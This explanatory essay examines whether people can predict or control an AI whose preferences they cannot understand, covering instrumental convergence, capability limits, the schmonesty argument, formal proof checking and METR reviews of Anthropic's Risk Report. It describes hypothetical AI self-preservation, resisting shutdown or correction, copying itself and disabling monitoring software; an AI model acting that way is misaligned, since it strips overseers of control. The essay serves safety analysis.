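In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that people may be able to predict what a superintelligence will do even if they cannot understand much of its thinking. He describes three ways to make such predictions. All three would be less reliable if its final preferences were incomprehensible, though some would be affected more than others.

The first route is design. If programmers can give an AI a stable goal, observers can expect it to pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Programmers can state any goal they have deliberately written, so this route has failed for any AI whose final preference is incomprehensible. Today's developers can't rely on this route anyway, because they train their models and don't write the goals.

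Inheritance, the second route, applies to an AI made by copying a human brain. Such an AI might keep the original person's motives even after becoming superintelligent. Bostrom advises caution, because the copying or a later enhancement could corrupt those motives. Language models are much more loosely connected to human minds, since they learn from what people have written, and this learning need not give them human motives.

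The third route, instrumental convergence, predicts that an AI will try to survive and gather resources. Bostrom expects this prediction to be more reliable for more intelligent AIs, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. It is also the only one of the three routes that doesn't require knowing anything about the AI's final preference.

If people could not understand an AI's preferences, they would therefore be unable to make the predictions most likely to reassure them, but would still have a reason to worry. From that reason, they can work out what to guard against. Whatever the AI ultimately wants, they can watch for it copying itself to other computers or disabling the software that monitors it.

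People can also limit what an AI can do. Carlsmith suggests keeping some systems off the internet and making others highly specialised. An AI brilliant at one kind of scientific research, but no good at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and might be just as useful for curing cancer. He warns that such limits have to improve as AI does. If Bob became a better hacker, he might get into the company's account without Carlsmith noticing. Developers could use other AI systems to enforce the limits, but then they would have to trust those systems.

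### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In his later essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be, Carlsmith argues that people could be safe with an AI whose motives were alien to them. He doesn't dispute that if an AI reshaped the whole future to suit slightly wrong long-term goals, the result would be almost worthless by human standards. But he thinks developers should be trying to build AI that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown. The safety of such an AI would depend mainly on which actions it rejected, and much less on which long-term outcome it most preferred.

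He compares this task to recognising cats. Image classifiers sometimes make mistakes that no person would, so they evidently don't recognise cats as people do. They can still be reliable enough to use on photographs unlike those in their training. Similarly, an AI might reject the actions it should reject, but for strange reasons.

Suppose developers train two AIs to tell the truth, and one ends up motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the first AI would refuse to lie to gain power, the second might refuse too, because honesty and schmonesty could agree in every dangerous case that actually comes up. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies, but you could still trust either of them in everyday situations.

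Carlsmith thinks small errors in a concept do less harm when an agent uses the concept to rule actions out than when it tries to maximize what the concept describes. A program that classifies cats slightly wrongly may still sort photographs well. But if someone uses it to search for the most catlike image possible, the search may find an image that scores highest only because of the program's errors. Most honest people rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action they can think of.

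Carlsmith admits that relying on an AI's objection to lying could go wrong in several ways. The AI might find a way to take power without lying. Its objection might be too weak to stop it, or so strong that it became too cautious to be useful. If it came to describe the world in new terms, its old concept of a lie might apply differently, much as the goal of de Blanc's agent did. Such failures are harder to predict when the AI's concept of a lie is alien to humans. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives, though he thinks it could work.

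Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to their book, they argue that even an AI with many human-like preferences would probably be disastrous. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might find the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that picks up billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. That could be a wonderful future, but there are many ways to satisfy the preference badly. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples, which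 are not predictions, to show that an AI must care about people in exactly the right way. They think careless developers are very unlikely to achieve this.

People can understand every preference in these examples. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI could ruin the future even if its makers knew exactly what it wanted, and Carlsmith's argument implies that an AI could be safe even if nobody could define schmonesty. Whether people can understand a preference is therefore a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

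The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an AI would do once it could arrange the future as it liked. Carlsmith asks whether it would seize that power while people still restricted its options. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep accepting restrictions. They say it would let people correct its mistakes, even when this greatly changed its later actions, only if it had a kind of injury to its ability to steer the world. They expect this injury to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable.

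They also expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike any in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to prevent this by making an AI more intelligent only while it has no way to go rogue, then training and testing it at its new level before giving it more freedom. But developers would need to know when the AI has no way to go rogue. This is harder to judge the more capable the AI is, because it may find options they can't foresee, just as an 11th-century builder listing every way to cool a house would have left out the air conditioner.

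### Checking a proof and checking a goal

People can sometimes verify an AI's work without understanding it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that its equations are mathematically well defined. Physicists use theories of this type to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the model's explanation runs to 1,147 pages, and that the five physicists who assessed the result don't claim to understand it fully. They still accepted the result on 10 November.

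They could do so because the model had also written the proof in about a million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The physicists on the committee, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard part was to establish whether the model had proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. They compared the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal statement OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

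Even so, not everyone agrees that the theorem is the one mathematicians had asked for. Proving that Yang–Mills theory exists is part of a Millennium Prize problem, which has an official written description. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University website, argues that this description excludes the kind of existence that OpenAI's model proved. Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the description, is on the committee that accepted the result. The dispute is about what the theorem means, even though mathematics is one of the most exact subjects.

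Nobody has a comparable standard for an AI's goals. To check a goal as Lean checks a proof, developers would need a formal statement meaning roughly "this AI wants nothing that would be disastrous for people". They would have to define *wants* in terms of the numbers inside a neural network, and *disastrous* in terms that covered outcomes they could not imagine. OpenAI's first formal statement was too weak despite physicists' decades of work on Yang–Mills theory.

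A proof can also be relied on even if its author is dishonest. If a hostile AI wrote a proof and the proof checker Lean accepted it, the theorem would still be true. Relying on an AI's account of its own goals, however, requires trusting the AI to be honest.

Developers can still try to prove narrower claims, such as that the software around a model never lets it open a network connection. Such a proof would hold whatever the model's preferences, but it would protect people only against dangers that someone had anticipated and specified.

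### Why the risk from current models may be low

AI companies argue for the safety of their models from many kinds of imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several claims about misalignment, where a model's aims conflict with those of its developers, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also claims that they are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. For this second claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, what it knows about how it trained the current ones, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the current models.

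A harmful preference that people could not understand would be an unnoticed misalignment, and this evidence would do little to rule it out. Earlier models may have been too simple to have such a preference, and researchers design tests to find problems they can describe. The claim about covert ability is more useful here, because if a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan without being caught, people are fairly safe from it whether or not they can understand its preferences.

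In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took a similar view of which evidence matters. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but removed nothing.

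Limited capability may not keep the risk low for long. A second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, developers will need good evidence about what it wants or firm control over what it can do. METR was not satisfied with Anthropic's evidence even for much less capable models, whose preferences, as far as anyone has found, people can put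 into words.
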